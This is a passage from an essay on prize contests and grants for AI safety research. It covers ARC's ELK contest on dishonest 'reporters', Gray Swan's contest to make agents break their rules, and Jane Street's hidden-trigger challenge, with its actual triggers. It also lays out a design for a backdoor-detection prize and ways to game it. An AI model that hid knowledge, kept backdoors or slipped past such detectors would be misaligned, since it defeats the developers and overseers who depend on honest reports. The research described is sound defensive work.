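The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit, ran the first of these contests. In the contest's example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The system's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but a person watching the video still sees it. The developers therefore want a "reporter", a program that reads that internal state and answers questions truthfully.

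The developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. An honest reporter gets all of those right, but so does a reporter that has learned to say whatever a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the person is wrong, and the developers have no training examples of such cases.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the rules of its contest in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Entrants proposed training methods, and ARC tried to think of a counterexample to each, meaning a situation in which the method would fail. A method earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample already published, and could earn $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and needed a new idea to defeat it.

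One prizewinner suggested penalising a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. For example, above a certain speed, the thief can raise the screen without the camera catching it. An honest reporter gives the same answer just below and just above that speed, while a dishonest one switches from "gone" to "safe". ARC replied that the system might store its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers could also change abruptly.

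*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and used slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest*, ARC ran the contest mostly to find researchers to hire, so it may still have got what it wanted.

Later research has made more progress with particular models than with the general problem. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used Qwen3, a family of open models trained to hide what they know about sensitive topics. Some of the best methods were simple, such as writing the first words of the model's answer for it or showing it examples of good answers. An earlier benchmark, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used models trained to keep secrets,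 but acknowledges that a longer conversation might have been enough to reveal them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the general problem mathematically and shows that correct feedback during training can, under certain circumstances, give a model an incentive to answer honestly. But developers can't give correct feedback about facts they can't see, and the paper's title suggests that Friedl, Ward and colleagues doubt there is a general solution. If they are right, nobody could have won a prize for a complete solution, so ARC was sensible to pay for partial progress.

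### Contests for tests

In the Inverse Scaling Prize, researchers looked for tasks on which larger models score worse, as a warning that some faults might grow with scale. In one winning task, the model had to end a famous saying with an unusual word. Larger models had memorized the saying more reliably and were more likely to give the usual ending. Soon afterwards, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the 11 winning tasks on a model trained with five times as much computing power as those in the contest. Only four of the tasks still showed the effect. On six others, scores fell as models grew but then rose again.

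SafeBench awarded prizes for AI safety benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran it with money from Schmidt Sciences. According to the center's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy it was to score. Three entries won $50,000 each, and five won $20,000 each.

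One of SafeBench's top winners was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that the AI safety institutes later used in their joint tests of agents. The American and British institutes and Anthropic had already used it to evaluate frontier models. Another top winner, AgentDojo, tests whether an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in the data it reads. SafeBench therefore spent very little to produce tools that governments need, though some of the winners might have done the same work without a prize, because the rules in *$250K in Prizes* allowed researchers to submit any suitable paper published after the contest opened.

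In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute helped the security company Gray Swan run a contest with cash prizes for making AI agents break their rules. Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Gray Swan's results show the top five entrants tied at 924 different breaks, probably because they had broken everything on offer, so they were ranked by speed. First place paid $2,000, and the top ten also won fast-tracked job interviews with both organisations. The institute saw many attacks and met some skilled attackers for very little money, but the contest didn't reward anyone for a better defence.

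### Jane Street's hidden triggers

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find the triggers for backdoors it had planted in language models. Entrants received a small warm-up model and three altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters.

According to tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved the warm-up. The warm-up model's trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made it recite the golden ratio in English. Three people solved the first large model, and nobody solved the other two. The first large model's trigger was a grid of dots and letter Os showing the starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The model responded by working out the next position.

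False leads were a bigger problem than a lack of leads. When tushard began a prompt with "Current year: 2025.", the first model wrote code that handled passwords unsafely, but not when the year was 2026. This looked just like a backdoor until the greeting "Hello." turned out to have the same effect as 2025.

In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed to have found the triggers for all three large models after six weeks of work with Claude and a panel of five AI models that debated strategy. The answers Jane Street published in May showed that Kruger was wrong about all three. Under the supposed triggers, each model had agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it normally refused to do, but the models were only playing the roles that the prompts suggested. Kruger's analysis of the first model's weights had turned up the dots and Os in the published answer,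 but Kruger had dismissed them as noise.

Another entrant did find the Game of Life trigger. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how, on the last day, the entrant subtracted the original model's weights from the altered ones, listed the words and symbols most affected, and asked Google's Gemini what they had in common. A more direct method had worked on the warm-up model but would have cost too much on the large ones. A contest on large models therefore favours entrants with money, even when the organisers give away the weights.

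### What Delaney would pay for

Delaney thinks the best target for a prize is compute verification, which means checking what people use AI chips for. One idea is a device that lets a data centre run finished models but not train new ones. A funder could pay for a working prototype or promise in advance to buy a set number of devices.

For example, a government might promise to buy 10,000 units of a device at $1,000 each if the device lets a server answer questions at 90% or more of its normal speed but makes training at least 100 times slower. Two laboratories could measure both figures, and their results should agree. They would also have to try to bypass the device, as a cheating government would. The $10 million purchase would help supply the verification method that the Paris Declaration lacks.

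Delaney puts AI control in the middle. Control research aims to limit the damage a model can do even if it is working against its users. A prize organiser could ask entrants to use a weak model to supervise a strong one, catching its malicious actions with a minimum reliability and within a fixed computing budget.

Some interpretability problems also suit prizes, such as finding hidden triggers, as in Jane Street's contest. But the field changes quickly, and a prize for improving a particular technique could pay for work that researchers have already abandoned. Organisers can reduce this risk by specifying the result and letting entrants choose the method, as Jane Street did.

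Delaney is pessimistic about a technical prize for alignment as a whole, because nobody can say precisely what a solution would look like. Developers want a model to act well in situations nobody has thought of, perhaps when it is more capable than the people testing it. ARC took on one narrow part of this problem and still had to rely on its own judgement.

Governments choosing targets for prizes could start with the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, helped to write. It covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling those systems once they are in use. It lists research topics, so a prize organiser would still have to turn each one into a goal with a test. That looks feasible for monitoring tools, but much less so for specifying what people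 want an AI system to do.

### A billion dollars and a jury

A funder could let experts judge entries instead of setting technical criteria. Delaney describes a prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that alignment is solved. Entrants could not win by exploiting a badly written rule, and a sum that large would attract talented people from other fields.

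Delaney doesn't favour a single $1 billion prize, because progress will probably come in many small steps. The likeliest winner would be a frontier developer, which has the models and staff and already has reasons to do the work. A small team with one chance in 100,000 of winning would have expected winnings of only $10,000. Such a large prize would also put the judging panel under enormous pressure, since wrongly awarding it might persuade governments that a dangerous model was safe.

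A reader of Delaney's essay proposes spreading the money out. For each of ten years, starting in 2027, a jury would award $10 million to whoever had most helped things go well that year. New juries would then judge the same year again after two years, three years and so on up to ten. With ten juries for each of ten years, the total is

10 × 10 × $10 million = $1 billion.

This is a better design than the single prize, because later juries can correct earlier mistakes. The encryption scheme SIKE, for example, might have won an award in 2021, a year before two researchers broke it. But most of the money would arrive long after researchers had paid for their work. Juries would also struggle to recognise people who had prevented a disaster, since nobody would have seen it happen.

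### Grants for work that nobody can score

UK AISI chose grants for its largest alignment programme, the Alignment Project. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the programme's total funding at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That is about £450,000 for each of the first 60 projects. Staff shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The winners are in eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*.

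The projects would be hard to turn into contests. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Nobody could have written a scoring rule for either project in advance. Few of the 800 applicants could have paid for years of research in the hope of winning a prize, and many would have needed the computing power that the programme also provides.

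UK AISI says that in a separate programme, the Challenge Fund, it normally pays monthly in arrears and requires reports on milestones to limit its losses when research fails. Grant programmes are easy to stop. The institute had planned another Alignment Project round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely.

Countries with little power over AI developers can still offer grants and prizes. The British institute can't give orders to an American company, but it can pay researchers at Stanford to make AI training more predictable. Canada and Australia contribute to the same project through their own institutes. Iceland or Kenya could also fund such research, and any published method would be available to developers everywhere. A small country could also run prizes without the American limits on who can win cash.

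Tantum Collins, who has worked at the White House and DeepMind, argues in Wiblin and Harris's *Tantum Collins on what he’s learned as an AI policy insider* (2023) that governments should pay for some safety research if markets don't give companies enough reason to do it. A small country's main weakness is that it can't make developers use the research it pays for. It would do best to fund methods that are cheap to adopt, or tests that outsiders can run without a developer's help.

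### A contest to find backdoors

The previous section described a hypothetical $2 million NIST prize for software that detects backdoors. In this version of the contest, each team submits a program that examines a model's weights and predicts whether the model has a backdoor. The program doesn't have to find the trigger. The organiser runs every program on its own computers, without internet access, and allows $5 of computing per model.

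The organiser first releases 60 practice models with the answers. It trains the hidden test set of 200 models, half of them with backdoors, only after entries close, so that nobody can study or leak them beforehand. *K Prize round one closed; what's next* (Konwinski, 2025) describes a programming contest for AI that used the same order, with 616 teams entering before the organisers started to collect the test questions.

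The organiser then publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer list. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the answers, but anyone can later check that nobody has changed them. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* makes a similar commitment for its contest, which has seven small models, five of them decoys.

Small models would also keep costs down. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, Jane Street apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours to train its three large models. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that comes to $60,000, more than the prize.

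The backdoors should vary in strength. In a 2024 contest, the organisers poisoned 25% of the training examples to make sure the backdoors were strong (*Competition Report*, 2024), but a real attacker would probably poison far fewer. The organiser should also keep the planted behaviour secret, because in *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) the people searching language models for planted behaviour needed hints to succeed.

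A program may raise at most five false alarms on the 100 clean models. This limit matters because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose 10 models in a library of 10,000 have backdoors. A program that catches 70% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models would raise 7 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

Luck also affects which programs pass this test. A program that wrongly flags 2% of clean models in the long run would pass 98% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 10% would still pass 5.8% of the time.

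Halfway through the contest, the four best programs with published code receive $100,000 each. The other $1.6 million is for the final. ARC Prize, a contest for AI reasoning, pays for open-source entries in the same way (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, 2026).

The organiser first runs an existing scanner, such as the one Microsoft researchers Severi and Bullwinkel (2026) developed, and pays nothing for the backdoors the scanner finds. If it finds 20 of the 100, each of the remaining 80 is worth $20,000, shared equally among the teams that find it.

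Suppose team A finds 50 of these, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team A earns

30 × $20,000 + 20 × $10,000 = $800,000.

Team B earns $400,000, half as much as team A. A contest with one winner would have paid team B nothing, but its method is worth paying for because it caught ten backdoors that team A missed. Nobody found the last 20 backdoors, so the $400,000 set aside for them goes into the next round.

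The organiser pays a team only after it has released its code and a report that includes the methods that failed. Attackers will also read the code and try to build backdoors that it can't detect. In the next round, the people who plant the backdoors should therefore be given the winning programs and try to evade them, much as cryptographers attacked each other's designs in NIST's encryption contests.

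### Two ways to cheat

A team could detect the organiser's habits instead of the backdoors. For example, if the organiser altered only the models with backdoors, a program could flag every altered model by subtracting the original weights. Entrants in Jane Street's contest legitimately used such subtraction to decide where to look. Kruger went further and looked for clues to the triggers on the website of a person who had built the backdoors, including in his favourite bands.

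The organiser of a prize for detecting backdoors should give the clean models as much extra training, on harmless data, as the backdoored models received, so that a program can't tell them apart by the extra training alone. It should also hire several independent groups to plant the backdoors and keep one group's methods out of the practice set. A program that had learned only the other groups' habits would miss that group's backdoors.

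A team could also enter many versions of a poor program and hope that one gets lucky. With twenty versions that each wrongly flag 10% of clean models, and whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.058)²⁰ ≈ 70%.

The fix is to allow one final entry per team, check team members' identities, and test each successful program on another 100 clean models before paying. A single poor program would pass both tests only about 0.3% of the time. The identity check also stops a team from entering the same program under two names to collect two shares of the prize.

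### When AI writes the entries

AI has made both kinds of cheating easier, and it can also overwhelm an honest contest with entries. For example, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had 1,665 papers on its list *STOC 2027 Submissions* in November 2026, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits each author to five submissions, publishes submissions with the authors' names, and requires a video in which an author explains the work.

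An increase in proposals would most affect contests that rely on experts' opinions. If ARC's judges had spent two hours on each of their 197 proposals, the work would have taken one person about ten weeks. Ten times as many proposals would have taken almost two years. Delaney hopes that advanced AI can eventually help judge prizes, but the several AI models that advised Kruger did not prevent the mistake.

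In the backdoor contest, the organiser could test an entry on all 200 models for $1,000 and wouldn't need to know whether a person or an AI had written it. Testing 1,000 entries this way would cost $1 million, half the purse. The organiser could reduce the total to $150,000 by first running each entry on 20 models for $100 and sending only the best 50 to the full test.

Kruger's entry shows why easy checking has become so valuable. It was long and detailed, described control tests, and convinced at least one person who had worked on the same puzzle. Experts judging it on the quality of its argument might have given it a prize, but Jane Street could compare it with the answers.

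Grant reviewers have no correct answers to check proposals against, and AI can write persuasive proposals as easily as it writes contest entries. If the institute reopens the Alignment Project, it may receive far more than 800 applications. Its reviewers may have to rely more on interviews and past work, which would favour established researchers over newcomers.
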